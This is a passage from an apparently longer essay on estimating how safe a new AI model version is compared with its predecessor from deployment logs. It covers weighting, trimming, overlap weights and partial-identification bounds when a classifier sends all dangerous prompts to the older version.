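In the example, the weights add up to 999,000 because the thousand dangerous prompts are missing, and dividing 76.5 by 999,000 gives 7.66 per 100,000. Recording safety instead of harm gives the same answer. But dividing by 999,000 is equivalent to assuming the dangerous prompts have the average harm rate of all the others, 0.0077%. That is about 40 times lower than the new version's rate on borderline prompts and about 650 times lower than the predecessor's rate on dangerous ones.

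| Estimator | Implied harm rate on dangerous prompts | New version's total per 100,000 | D per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability, harm recorded as 1 | 0% | 7.65 | −11.75 |
| Self-normalised | 0.0077% | 7.66 | −11.74 |
| Inverse-probability, safety recorded as 1 | 100% | 107.65 | +88.25 |

Self-normalisation is usually the better choice when every type has some data. Here the two usual estimates agree to within 0.01, and a developer that ran both as a check on each other might take their agreement as reassurance. They agree only because dangerous prompts are rare and the other prompts are nearly harmless. (Doubly robust estimators, which combine weights with a model's predictions, fill the cell with whatever the model predicts.)

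A theorem by Sachdeva and colleagues provides a test for a missing type that needs only the logged weights. On average, the mean weight over the whole log plus the share of the target without support equals one. The mean here is 999,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.999, so one prompt in a thousand is missing. Detecting a rare type takes a very large log, because the mean weight varies by chance from one log to another. For a million prompts, its standard error is about 0.001, which is as large as the gap from one. With ten million prompts, the gap would be about three standard errors. The test also fails if prompts are grouped badly. If the developer merges borderline and dangerous prompts into a single "sensitive" type with an exposure probability of 0.18, the mean weight is exactly one.

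### When a few dangerous prompts slip through

Real classifiers miss some dangerous prompts, so the exposure probability for these prompts may be tiny instead of zero. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of them. Of the 1,000 dangerous prompts in a log of a million, 10 then reach the new version, and each gets a weight of 100. Suppose also that the new version's true harm rate on dangerous prompts is 5%, which makes its true total 12.65 per 100,000 and the true D −6.75.

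The new version is more likely than not to handle all ten prompts safely, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. Each harmful response adds 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or 10 per 100,000, when the true contribution of the whole type is 5. Ignoring the noise in the other types, the developer will see one of these results:

| Harmful responses among the ten | Probability | New version's estimated total | Estimated D |
|---|---|---|---|
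| None | 60% | 7.65 | −11.75 |
| One | 32% | 17.65 | −1.75 |
| Two or more | 9% | 27.65 or more | +8.25 or more |

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many such logs. But the developer has only one log, and none of the possible results is within 5 per 100,000 of the truth. The most likely result is the same as when the prompt type was missing altogether.

In that case, the usual margin of error leaves out the uncertainty about this prompt type, because analysts calculate it from the variation in the data and ten safe responses have none. Yet ten safe responses out of ten are compatible, at the 95% level, with a harm rate as high as 26%. To expect even twenty harmful responses from this type, the developer would need 400 missed prompts, which would require a log of 40 million.

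The other problem, which more data would not fix, is that a weight of 100 makes each missed prompt represent itself and 99 prompts that the classifier caught. That would be valid if the missed prompts were typical of dangerous prompts, but they probably aren't.

The dangerous prompts that the classifier missed could draw harmful responses more or less often than the rest. If they are well-disguised attacks that also get past the new version, it might respond harmfully to 30% of them, and the estimated contribution of dangerous prompts would settle at 30 per 100,000 instead of 5 as the log grew. If they are requests too vague for the classifier to flag, the rate might be 1% and the estimate would settle at 1 per 100,000. The log can't distinguish these cases.

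### Effective sample size and clipping

Analysts have a standard measure of how much precision uneven weights cost them. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of cases when all the weights are equal, and is close to one when a single case has nearly all the weight.

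In the example, the new version has no responses to dangerous prompts, yet its 496,800 responses have an effective sample size of 492,840, or 99% of the maximum. The effective sample size is calculated only from responses that exist, so it doesn't show that a prompt type is missing. Adding the ten missed prompts, each with a weight of 100, lowers it to about 470,600. That is still 95% of the maximum, although the result for dangerous prompts is now based on only ten responses. A developer should therefore calculate the effective sample size separately for each prompt type, which would make the problem obvious.

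Even for the prompt types with plenty of data, the figure is too optimistic because it doesn't reflect how rare harm is. The new version's estimate of 7.65 per 100,000 comes from about 30 harmful responses, including about 5 borderline ones with a weight of 5. Its standard error is about 1.5 per 100,000, a fifth of the estimate, and the borderline responses account for more than half of the variance.

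*Clipping* caps the large weights but keeps the cases, unlike trimming, which drops the prompt type and changes the estimand. If the developer caps weights at 20, a harmful response to one of the ten missed prompts adds 2 per 100,000 instead of 10. The estimate becomes much steadier but also lower, because the prompt type contributes an average of 1 per 100,000 instead of 5. D therefore averages −10.75, while its true value is −6.75.

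Clipping reduces the root-mean-square error here, which is the usual standard for such trade-offs. The typical error in the dangerous type's contribution is about 7 per 100,000 without clipping and about 4 with the cap at 20. However, ignoring the ten prompts altogether would also reduce the error, to exactly 5 every time. Root-mean-square error treats underestimating harm as no worse than overestimating it by the same amount. This matters in a safety comparison because clipping can only lower a harm count, and the new version is the one with the large weights.

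### How far the diagnostics can warn

Effective sample size gives some indication of risk. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested it on a different problem, choosing who should get a treatment or an offer when the budget covers only some people. Li built logs from five datasets where the right answer was known or could be estimated from a randomised trial, and checked when weighting gave errors of more than 10%.

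A low effective sample size was a fairly good sign of trouble when Li compared logs produced by different decision rules. It scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.83 on a set of simulations that Li had held back. In that set, a simple warning rule flagged 21% of the cases, and the estimate was badly off in 52% of the flagged cases and 7% of the rest. Effective sample size was hardly any use for telling which estimates to trust within a single log, which is usually all that a developer comparing two versions has. Its correlation with the error was only −0.11 in the median log and had the right sign in 58% of logs.

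These results also assume known exposure probabilities. When Li estimated them from the data, weighting failed in 37% to 63% of cases, depending on the model, up from 6.3%. With a logistic regression, the warning score fell to 0.54, close to chance. With the crudest method, which gives everyone the same exposure probability, it fell to 0.05, so the estimates that looked safest were nearly always the worst.

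In the example, the developer knows its own routing rule, but an outside researcher might know only that about half of all prompts went to the new version. That researcher would give every response the same weight, so the effective sample size would be 100% and the estimate would be 6.1 per 100,000, the misleading figure from the raw log.

Li's benchmark never includes a missing type. Every exposure probability in its main tests is at least 2%, so no weight exceeds 50, and clipping made no difference. When Li allowed probabilities as low as 0.5%, clipping reduced the median relative error from 0.111 to 0.090. The leaky classifier in the example has an exposure probability of 1%, which is below the range of the main tests.

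### Reweighting another model's responses

The other option is to reweight the predecessor's responses to dangerous prompts. This requires response support instead of prompt support, and the evidence from language models is discouraging.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried reweighting in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They compared five configurations: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-5 scored the quality of every response, and its scores were treated as the truth. The task was to rank the configurations using the first one's log.

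Self-normalised weighting ranked pairs of configurations correctly 38.3% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. For the three configurations that differed from the logging model in more than the seed, the effective sample size was below 1%. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%, but ranking accuracy rose only to 47.1%.

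They explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error (SE) of any estimate of this kind:

SE ≥ σ × α ÷ √(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

For a region of prompts and responses that matters for the new model, α is the share of the new model's output in that region, β is the share of the log in it, n is the size of the log, σ is the minimum noise in the outcomes there, and χ² measures how differently the two models spread their output within the region. If little of the log falls in the region, β is small and the limit is high.

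The formula also applies to the ten missed prompts. For dangerous prompts that reach the new version, α is 0.001, β is 0.00001, n is a million, σ is about 0.22, and χ² is zero if the misses are typical. The limit is then about 6.9 per 100,000, larger than the 5 per 100,000 that the developer wants to measure. If β is zero, the formula has no finite value, but the calculated margin of error still looks small because the missing type now biases the estimate instead of adding noise to it.

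To measure β in their own data, Landesberg and Narayan defined the region as the responses least surprising to the new model that together make up 90% of its output. They recommend against weighting if less than 70% of the log falls in this region. The share was 80% for the configuration that differed only in its seed and between 19% and 49% for the others. They estimate that poor overlap made the limit on the standard error 24 to 61 times higher for these other configurations.

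With α at 0.9, a β of 0.19 raises the limit by a factor of only about 2, so most of the increase must come from the mismatch within the region rather than from coverage. The smoothing probably also contributed to the poor ranking. An effective sample size of 95% means that the weights vary by only about 22% around their average, so the weighted average stays close to the logging model's own score whichever configuration is being evaluated. This would also explain why the smoothed estimates had a small average error, 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, but could not rank the configurations.

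Even the copy with a different seed had an effective sample size of only 26% before smoothing, when it should have been about 100%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to unreliable probabilities from the models' interfaces, so more reliable probabilities might give better results.

Generating new responses worked much better. Each configuration answered the prompts itself, and a cheap AI judge calibrated against GPT-5's scores graded the answers. This ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly on average, and accuracy reached 99% with GPT-5 scores for 5% of the responses. But the judge, which was calibrated on the first model's answers, overrated deliberately unhelpful answers by 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale. A judge calibrated on the predecessor's answers might likewise misgrade a new kind of harmful answer.

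Weighting can also fail in a way that looks like precision. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, simulated 1,000 scored outputs from an old model and used them to estimate the average score of a new one, 200 times at each of five distances between the two:

| Distance between the models | Average error of weighting | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 6.91 | 18.07 |
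| 3 | 8.68 | 8.83 |
| 4 | 9.87 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 11.45 | 0.00 |

As overlap weakens, the estimates first become erratic, then consistently wrong. At the largest distance, the weights were almost all zero, so the estimate was about zero in every run and the error was the new model's entire score. No exposure probability in the simulation was exactly zero, so a prompt type that is very nearly missing has the same effect as one that is missing. A developer who repeated the analysis on fresh logs would keep getting the same wrong answer. The mean weight would at least reveal the problem here, since it should be close to one.

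The same thing happened with real models. Xiang and colleagues used human judgements of one model, Koala 13B, to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of a group of weaker models. The true figure was 75.5%. The weighted estimate was off by 41 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over ten runs.

Their own method does not need response probabilities. It represents each prompt and response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It then uses human judgements to correct an AI judge, giving more weight to the human-judged responses that lie near those of the model being evaluated. This reduced the error for GPT-4 to between 3 and 5 points. But the method still assumes that the human-judged responses overlap with the evaluated model's responses in that space, and it needs responses from that model, which the developer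 in the example doesn't have for dangerous prompts.

Xiang and colleagues say that no finite sample can prove this overlap, so they offer a rough check. For each response from the model being evaluated, they divide the distance to the nearest human-judged response by the distance to the nearest other response from the same model. A ratio near one suggests good coverage. On the Chatbot Arena data, the ratio was about 0.98, and no response had a ratio above two. On RewardBench 2, another set of human preferences, the ratio was between 5.7 and 5.9, and about 94% of responses were above two.

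That contrast is less clear than it looks. The distance to the human-judged responses was only about 10% greater on RewardBench 2. The ratio was high there mostly because the evaluated model's responses were much closer to one another, so the high ratio may partly reflect repetition in the data. An average ratio would also miss a rare prompt type. If dangerous prompts had a ratio of 6 and all the others had a ratio of 1, the average would be 1.005.

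### GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 on different prompts

Reweighting works when each version has seen every prompt type. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) describes a case from Microsoft. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 short prompts and rated them for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. By each prompt's highest rating, 396 were safe, 236 were low severity, 274 medium and 344 high. The researchers sent 961 randomly chosen prompts to GPT-5.1 and the other 289 to GPT-4, with content filters off, and annotators then rated the responses for harm.

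No prompt went to both models, so Hu and colleagues adjusted for severity by averaging each model's harm rates at each severity level, using a common mix of severities. This is equivalent to inverse-probability weighting with exposure probabilities counted from the log. The adjusted harm rate was 11.79% for GPT-4 and 11.24% for GPT-5.1. The difference was 0.56 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.73 to +5.14, so the data don't show which model is safer.

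The adjustment requires both models to have received prompts at every severity level. The paper doesn't break the levels down by model, but random assignment makes it extremely unlikely that either model is missing one. GPT-4 should have received about 80 of the 344 high-severity prompts, and the probability that it received none is about 1 in 10³⁹. It received at least one, because the paper includes an example of GPT-4 refusing a high-severity request about a mass shooting. If a filter had sent all high-severity prompts to one model, the adjustment would not have been possible.

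This collection has plenty of dangerous prompts only because annotators wrote them. High-severity prompts make up 27.5% of it, while dangerous prompts make up 0.1% of the example's traffic, so the 11% harm rates apply to the collection's mix and not to everyday use. Even with this much dangerous data, the interval is almost nine points wide, mainly because GPT-4 answered only 289 prompts. Severity is also a coarse way to group prompts. The two models together responded with sexual content to 24.9% of sexual prompts, but with hateful content to only 7.3% of hateful ones. If one model happened to receive more sexual prompts at the same severity, adjusting for severity would not correct for it.

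Hu and colleagues also gave six other models the same 600 public prompts, with GPT-5 as the grader. This time they found that Grok 4 gave harmful responses to 20.2% of the prompts, significantly more than each of the other five, whose rates ranged from 8.0% to 15.5%. This comparison needed no weights because every model had answered every prompt.

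## Trimming and overlap weights

A developer that cannot fill the empty cell can leave it out and compare the two versions only on prompts that both have answered. Statisticians have several methods for doing this, and often have good reasons to use them in medicine. But each one changes the developer's estimand. In the example, the new estimand excludes the prompts that produced a quarter of the predecessor's harmful responses.

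### Trimming

*Trimming* drops the prompt types whose exposure probability is too close to 0 or 1 and rescales the remaining shares to add up to 100%. In the example, it removes the dangerous prompts and keeps the other 99.9% of the target distribution. The predecessor's total becomes (9.9 + 4.5) ÷ 0.999 = 14.41 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts, and the new version's becomes 7.65 ÷ 0.999 = 7.66.

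The self-normalised estimator also gave 7.66 for the new version, but the developer compared that with 19.4, the predecessor's total including the dangerous prompts. Trimming removes the dangerous prompts from both versions' totals, so the totals cover the same mix of prompts.

Yang and Ding (2017) give a medical example in *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores*. Patients with stage I breast cancer had never received a particular chemotherapy, so clinicians redefined the study population as patients with stages II to IV. The study can support sound conclusions about those patients, but not about patients with stage I.

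The most common rule is to drop every case with an exposure probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. It comes from Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, who asked which cases to drop in order to estimate the average effect on the remaining ones as precisely as possible. Suppose that outcomes have the same variance, σ², for every type and both versions. In a log of n prompts, the estimated difference between the versions on type x then has the variance

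σ² ÷ [n × p(x) × e(x) × (1 − e(x))]

If e(x) is the share of prompts of type x that go to the new version, then e(x) × (1 − e(x)) is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0099 when only one prompt in a hundred goes to the new version. The uneven split makes the variance about 25 times larger for the same number of prompts. Dropping a type with such an uneven split lowers the variance by removing a noisy part of the estimate, but raises it by shrinking the sample. Crump and colleagues prove that the best balance is to keep a type if its value of 1 ÷ [e(x) × (1 − e(x))] is at most twice the average among the types kept.

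Suppose the classifier in the example misses 1% of the dangerous prompts. The value is then 4 for ordinary prompts, 6.25 for borderline ones and 101 for dangerous ones. Ordinary and borderline prompts together average 4.02, so the limit is twice that, 8.04, and the rule keeps prompts with exposure probabilities between about 0.15 and 0.85. It drops all the dangerous prompts, including the few that the new version answered. The simpler rule of keeping probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 drops them too.

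Crump and colleagues tested the simple rule on a range of simulated distributions of exposure probabilities. The resulting variance was never more than 4% above the variance with the best cut-off, and trimming sometimes reduced the variance by a factor of ten. They also applied their method to a job training dataset that compares 185 trainees with 2,490 people from a household survey. In the year before the programme, the trainees had earned about $1,500 on average and the survey group about $19,000. The best cut-off removed 2,363 of the 2,675 people, because hardly anyone in the survey resembled a trainee.

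The simple rule can fail badly in a staged release. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, point out that it can discard most of a sample when one group is much larger than the other. If a developer sent a random 5% of all prompts to the new version, the rule would discard the entire log, even though a random 5% is good evidence. The rule based on the average would keep all of it.

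The assumption of equal variances also fails in a safety comparison. Crump and colleagues adopt it partly because, in their experience, variances rarely differ by a factor of ten or more. But the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a low rate is roughly the rate itself, so the predecessor's variance is about 475 times larger on dangerous prompts than on ordinary ones. If the developer used the real variances from the example in the general version of the rule, the rule would drop the borderline prompts too and leave only ordinary prompts for comparing the versions. Harm rates can be estimated most precisely where harm is rare, so a rule that minimises variance favours the prompts that matter least for safety.

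### Overlap weights

*Overlap weights* need no cut-off. Li and colleagues weight each case by its probability of having gone to the other group. A response from the new version gets the weight 1 − e(x), and one from the predecessor gets e(x). Each prompt type then counts in proportion to

p(x) × e(x) × [1 − e(x)]

The product of the last two factors is 0.25 for ordinary prompts, 0.16 for borderline ones and 0 for dangerous ones. The predecessor's thousand answers to dangerous prompts therefore get zero weight and drop out of the comparison without anyone having to exclude them. The predecessor's total is 12.83 per 100,000 and the new version's is 6.71.

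If outcomes have equal variances, overlap weights give the most precise estimate of any weights in the family that Li and colleagues study. If the analyst estimates exposure probabilities with a logistic regression, the weighted groups also have exactly the same average on every characteristic in the model.

Li and colleagues show the benefit of overlap weights in a comparison of medical spending by White and Asian Americans. Inverse-probability weighting gave one Asian woman with an unusually high body mass index 32% of the total weight of 1,522 Asian respondents, whereas the largest overlap weight was 0.08%. In the same survey, estimates from trimming varied widely with the propensity-score cut-offs. The estimated gap in spending between White and Hispanic people was $446 with cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.99, but $1,247 with cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95.

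Estimated exposure probabilities cause a small problem when the true probability is zero. Suppose an outside researcher's logistic regression gave dangerous prompts an exposure probability of 1%. The predecessor's harmful answers to those prompts would then get a small weight, with no answers from the new version to compare them with. The predecessor's total would rise from 12.83 to 13.03, while the new version's would stay at 6.71.

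*Matching weights* replace e(x) × [1 − e(x)] with the smaller of e(x) and 1 − e(x). *Entropy weights* replace it with −[e(x) ln e(x) + (1 − e(x)) ln(1 − e(x))]. Both are largest for a type split evenly between the versions and zero for a type that only one version received. In the example, entropy weights give 13.19 against 6.92.

### The new version's own traffic

The developer can also compare the versions on the mix of prompts that the new version received. This is known in causal inference as the effect on the treated. Each of the new version's responses gets a weight of 1, and each of the predecessor's gets e(x) ÷ [1 − e(x)], which is 1 for ordinary prompts, 0.25 for borderline ones and 0 for dangerous ones. The predecessor's 7,200 borderline responses therefore count as 1,800, the number the new version gave. The predecessor's total is 11.78, and the new version's is 6.07, its raw rate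 in the log. Matching weights give the same result here because the new version never received more than half of any type of prompt.

This comparison needs less overlap than the others. It only requires that every type of prompt the new version received could also have gone to the predecessor, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Average treatment effect on the treated, under lack of positivity*. The example meets that condition, so the developer doesn't have to trim anything.

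It is also useful for measuring the release's effect so far. Over the new version's 496,800 prompts, the difference of 5.71 per 100,000 means about 28 fewer harmful responses than the predecessor would have given. But the developer's routing determined which prompts the new version received, and the mix would change if the release widened.

### Why the methods agree

| Comparison | Borderline share of the mix | Dangerous share | Predecessor per 100,000 | New version per 100,000 | Predecessor ÷ new version |
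|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full target distribution | 0.90% | 0.1% | 19.4 | unknown | unknown |
| Trimmed | 0.90% | 0 | 14.41 | 7.66 | 1.88 |
| Entropy weights | 0.65% | 0 | 13.19 | 6.92 | 1.91 |
| Overlap weights | 0.58% | 0 | 12.83 | 6.71 | 1.91 |
| New version's own traffic | 0.36% | 0 | 11.78 | 6.07 | 1.94 |

In every restricted comparison, the new version is about twice as safe. The arithmetic guarantees this agreement, so it does not confirm the result. The predecessor's harm rate is 2 times the new version's on ordinary prompts and 1.67 times on borderline ones, so any mix of those two types must give a ratio between 1.67 and 2.

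Choosing different weights would not make it possible to estimate the difference between versions on prompts that only one has seen. *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (2025) gives the general condition that a weighted average effect can be estimated only if it gives zero weight to the cases where overlap fails. A larger sample would not help either, because an overlap-weighted estimate does not generally converge on the effect in the whole population (Diop, Cumming and colleagues, 2021, *Confounding adjustment methods for multi-level treatment comparisons under lack of positivity*). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, say that trimming yields "a totally different estimand".

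How much this matters depends on the missing harm rate. The original estimand is the sum of two parts:

D = 0.999 × (difference on the prompts kept) + 0.001 × (difference on dangerous prompts)

The first part is −6.75 per 100,000. Suppose the new version's harm rate on dangerous prompts is 20%, perhaps because it can write working exploits where the predecessor's attempts failed. The second part is then 0.001 × (20% − 5%), or +15 per 100,000, and D is +8.25. The new version's true total is 27.65, about 43% worse than the predecessor's 19.4. All four restricted comparisons would be unchanged and would still show the new version as about twice as safe.

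Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, split the effect in the same way. They propose a sensitivity analysis for the missing part because, they say, the bias from trimming is often hard to quantify.

### When some failures are worse than others

So far, every harmful response has counted the same. A developer that cares more about working malware than about a nasty joke can give each prompt type a severity weight, s(x), and compare expected harm instead of the number of harmful responses:

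Σ p(x) × s(x) × [new harm rate on x − old harm rate on x]

Suppose a harmful response to an ordinary or borderline prompt counts as 1 and one to a dangerous prompt counts as 100. Per 100,000 prompts, the predecessor's expected harm is 9.9 + 4.5 + 500 = 514.4, and 97% of it comes from dangerous prompts. The table shows the effect of other weights, again with a harm rate of 20% for the new version on dangerous prompts:

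| Weight of a dangerous failure | Share of the predecessor's expected harm from dangerous prompts | New version's expected harm ÷ predecessor's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 78% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 97% | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 4.0 |

Nobody knows the right weight, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. At a weight of three, dangerous prompts already account for half of the predecessor's expected harm. The trimmed comparison contains no dangerous prompts, so the weight does not affect it.

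Severity weights also shrink the improvement the developer measured. The new version's advantage on ordinary and borderline prompts is 6.75 per 100,000, which is 1.3% of 514.4. A harm rate on dangerous prompts 0.07 percentage points higher than the predecessor's would cancel that gain.

### The case for a restricted comparison

The strongest statistical argument for trimming and overlap weights is that they make the estimate more precise. Suppose a log contains a million prompts, the classifier misses 1% of the dangerous ones, and both versions have a harm rate of 5% on those. The standard error of D over the full target distribution is then about 7.3 per 100,000, which is larger than the magnitude of D itself (−6.75). Trimming reduces the standard error to about 2.2, overlap weights to 1.9, and the comparison on the new version's own traffic to 1.8. With these smaller errors, the developer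 can be fairly confident that the new version is safer on the prompts that both versions commonly receive.

Overlap weights also gave more reliable confidence intervals than trimming in simulations by Matsouaka and colleagues. The 95% intervals for trimmed estimates contained the true value only about 70% of the time in the worst cases, while those for overlap, matching and entropy weights contained it close to 95% of the time.

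Matsouaka and Zhou see no point in estimating an average effect for a whole population when part of the answer would be pure extrapolation. On this view, it is better to answer a question the data can answer and acknowledge that it differs from the original one.

Li and colleagues argue that the overlap population is often interesting in its own right. In medicine, it consists mostly of patients who could plausibly receive either treatment, often because doctors disagree about which is better. Research on those patients may be the most useful. Crump and colleagues do not claim that their subpopulation matters in itself, and they recommend reporting the restricted estimate alongside the full one.

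I think the cautious view fits model releases better. Doctors who split patients evenly between two treatments may be unsure which is better, but a developer who splits prompts evenly between two model versions usually isn't worried about those prompts. In the example, the exposure probability falls as prompts get more dangerous, so overlap weights are largest for the prompts the developer expected to cause the least trouble.

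Some decisions need only the restricted comparison. If the fallback stays in place and catches every dangerous prompt, the deployed system's D is −6.75 per 100,000, which is the part that trimming keeps. Calling the system "twice as safe" would still exaggerate, because its total falls by only about a third.

A restricted comparison can also justify stopping a release. Crump and colleagues suggest their approach for finding out whether a treatment harms at least some group of people. Similarly, worse results from the new version on borderline prompts would be a good reason for concern, however it did on the dangerous ones. But good results on borderline prompts don't establish that the version handles dangerous ones safely.

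### Is the dropped type too rare to matter?

Trimming only one prompt in a thousand can still change the average harm rate considerably, because the predecessor's harm rate is 500 times higher on dangerous prompts than on ordinary ones. In many medical studies, it would be reasonable to defend trimming by pointing out how few patients it removed, since a tiny group can hardly change the average unless its outcomes are extremely different.

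Because dangerous prompts are rare, they can lead to at most 100 harmful responses per 100,000, but that is far more than the new version's lead of 6.75 on all other prompts. For that lead to hold even if the new version complied with every dangerous request, dangerous prompts would have to make up fewer than about 7 in 100,000. If each dangerous failure counts 100 times as much as any other failure, the limit is about one prompt in 1.4 million.

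Trimming a small share of traffic is reassuring only if that share is small compared with the difference in harm rates between the versions. Readers can't judge this from a statement that the trimmed comparison covers 99.9% of prompts.

### What to report

A fair report should state which prompts the developer dropped and why, and what share of the target distribution and of expected harm they account for. The share of expected harm has to be calculated from the predecessor's harm on those prompts, because the new version's is unknown. The report should give that share with the developer's severity weights applied, and preferably without them as well.

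The developer should also report whether it fixed the cut-off before seeing the harm rates. Matsouaka and Zhou warn that arbitrary thresholds allow cherry-picking. Suppose the new version's harm rate on borderline prompts had been 1.5% instead of 0.3%. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, the new version would look worse, with a trimmed total of 18.47 per 100,000 against the predecessor's 14.41. Raising the lower cut-off to 0.25 would remove the borderline prompts and make the new version look twice as safe, at 5 against 10.

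Crump and colleagues guard against this by choosing the cut-off from the exposure probabilities, without looking at outcomes. Liu and colleagues similarly advise choosing the broad class of estimand in advance. But neither precaution is quite enough for a developer, because the developer sets the exposure probabilities. If it had sent only 5% of borderline prompts to the new version, a cut-off of 0.1 would have removed the borderline prompts even if it had been fixed months earlier. The report should therefore also give the routing rule and the date the developer adopted it.

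In the example, the developer could report that, on 99.9% of the target distribution, the new version gives 7.66 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts and the predecessor gives 14.41. It would add that the comparison excludes dangerous prompts because the classifier sent all of them to the predecessor. These prompts are 0.1% of the target distribution but account for 26% of the predecessor's harmful responses, and for 97% of its expected harm if a dangerous failure counts 100 times as much as any other. It would list the new version's total for the full target distribution as unknown next to these figures.

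## Bounds on the untested difference

Trimming and overlap weights give a precise answer to a narrower question. A developer can instead keep the original estimand and calculate every value of D consistent with the log. The new version's harm rate on dangerous prompts, h, must be between 0 and 1, so its total is between 7.65 and 107.65 per 100,000. D is therefore between −11.75 and +88.25, the values in World A and World B.

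The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind for treatment effects in 1990, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) repeats the reasoning. The average outcome if everyone received a treatment depends on both the people who received it and those who didn't, but the data give the average outcome under treatment only for the first group. If outcomes must lie between 0 and 1, the missing average can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the range for the whole population is as wide as the share of people who didn't receive the treatment. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when unlimited data would narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

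Manski's original bounds require no assumptions about how people came to receive a treatment, so they are very wide. In the example, an analyst who knew nothing about the routing could only place D between about −49,690 and +50,310 per 100,000. With a yes-or-no outcome, the range is always 100,000 per 100,000 wide and always contains zero. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the statistician William Cochran used the same idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but gave it up because the results were often too conservative.

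The developer's range is a thousand times narrower because it assigned ordinary and borderline prompts at random, which leaves only the dangerous prompts unknown. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, give the formula for this situation, using a threshold c on the exposure probability:

lower bound = ψ(c) − share of prompts with e(x) ≥ 1 − c

upper bound = ψ(c) + share of prompts with e(x) ≤ c

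Here ψ(c) is the new version's harm on types with an exposure probability above c, minus the predecessor's harm on types with an exposure probability below 1 − c. In the example, ψ(0) = 7.65 − 19.4 = −11.75. No type has an exposure probability of 1, and 0.1% of prompts have one of 0, so the formula gives bounds of −11.75 and +88.25.

A higher threshold helps if the classifier lets some dangerous prompts through. With c = 0.05, the ten that got through count as missing along with the other 990, so the bounds stay the same and do not depend on ten atypical answers.

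### Rarity and severity

The range is as wide as the missing type's share of the target distribution (100 per 100,000 in the example), so a rarer type leaves less uncertainty.

Even a rare prompt type can leave a lot of uncertainty if its failures are severe. With severity weights, the width of the bounds on D is p(x) × s(x), so a type that is ten times rarer but ten times worse leaves the same uncertainty. If a dangerous failure counts 100 times as much as any other, D lies between −506.75 and +9,493.25 per 100,000.

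Severity has no natural maximum, and Manski points out that if outcomes have no upper limit, the data alone can't bound their average. A grading scale with a top level restores the bounds, but somewhat artificially. On the four-level scale that Hu and colleagues used, a response that helps injure one person could get the same top rating as one that helps kill thousands.

A response can be more harmful than its prompt, so the prompt's severity is not a reliable upper bound on the response's severity. In the Microsoft data, 61% of responses were less severe than the prompt, 36% were equally severe, and 3% were more severe. In some of the more severe cases, the model added harmful detail to its answer to a benign prompt.

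### The break-even harm rate

In the example, D = −11.75 + 100 × h per 100,000, which is zero when h is 11.75%, the *break-even harm rate*. The new version is safer overall than its predecessor exactly when it responds harmfully to fewer than 11.75% of dangerous prompts.

This is more than twice the predecessor's own rate of 5%. The new version saves 6.75 harmful responses per 100,000 on ordinary and borderline prompts, and it can lose that many on the 100 dangerous ones before the totals are equal. The general formula is:

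break-even rate = predecessor's rate + lead on all other prompts ÷ (share × severity weight of the missing type)

| Dangerous share of target distribution | Severity weight | Width of the range for D, per 100,000 | Break-even harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 10 | 72.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 | 11.75% |
| 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 5.07% |

In the first and third rows, the share of ordinary prompts changes to offset the change in the dangerous share. As dangerous prompts become more common or more serious, the break-even rate falls towards 5%, and the comparison depends increasingly on whether the new version is worse than its predecessor on dangerous prompts.

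The break-even rate also depends on which alternative the bare model is compared with. The deployed system with its fallback has a total of 12.65, which the bare model matches when h is 5%. For a developer considering removing the classifier, the relevant break-even rate is 5%, not 11.75%.

The break-even rate is more useful to a decision-maker than a point estimate of D because it doesn't require a guess at h. If the developer guesses 5%, the estimate is −6.75, and a reader who thinks 15% is more likely has to rework it to see how the result changes. People who disagree about h may still agree that it is below 11.75%, or that nobody knows whether it is. Manski makes a similar case for weak assumptions, which researchers with different beliefs can all accept, and uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. The break-even rate also makes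 testing easier, because a test only has to show whether the new version's rate is above or below 11.75% (a later section works out how many prompts that takes).

A range can also support a decision directly. Manski favours the *minimax-regret* rule. For each option, the decision-maker works out how much worse it could turn out than the best available option, and then picks the option for which this worst case is smallest. The developer has three options:

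| Option | Harmful responses per 100,000 | Largest regret | Harm rate on dangerous prompts at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the predecessor | 19.4 | 11.75 | 0% |
| Release with the fallback | 12.65 | 5 | 0% |
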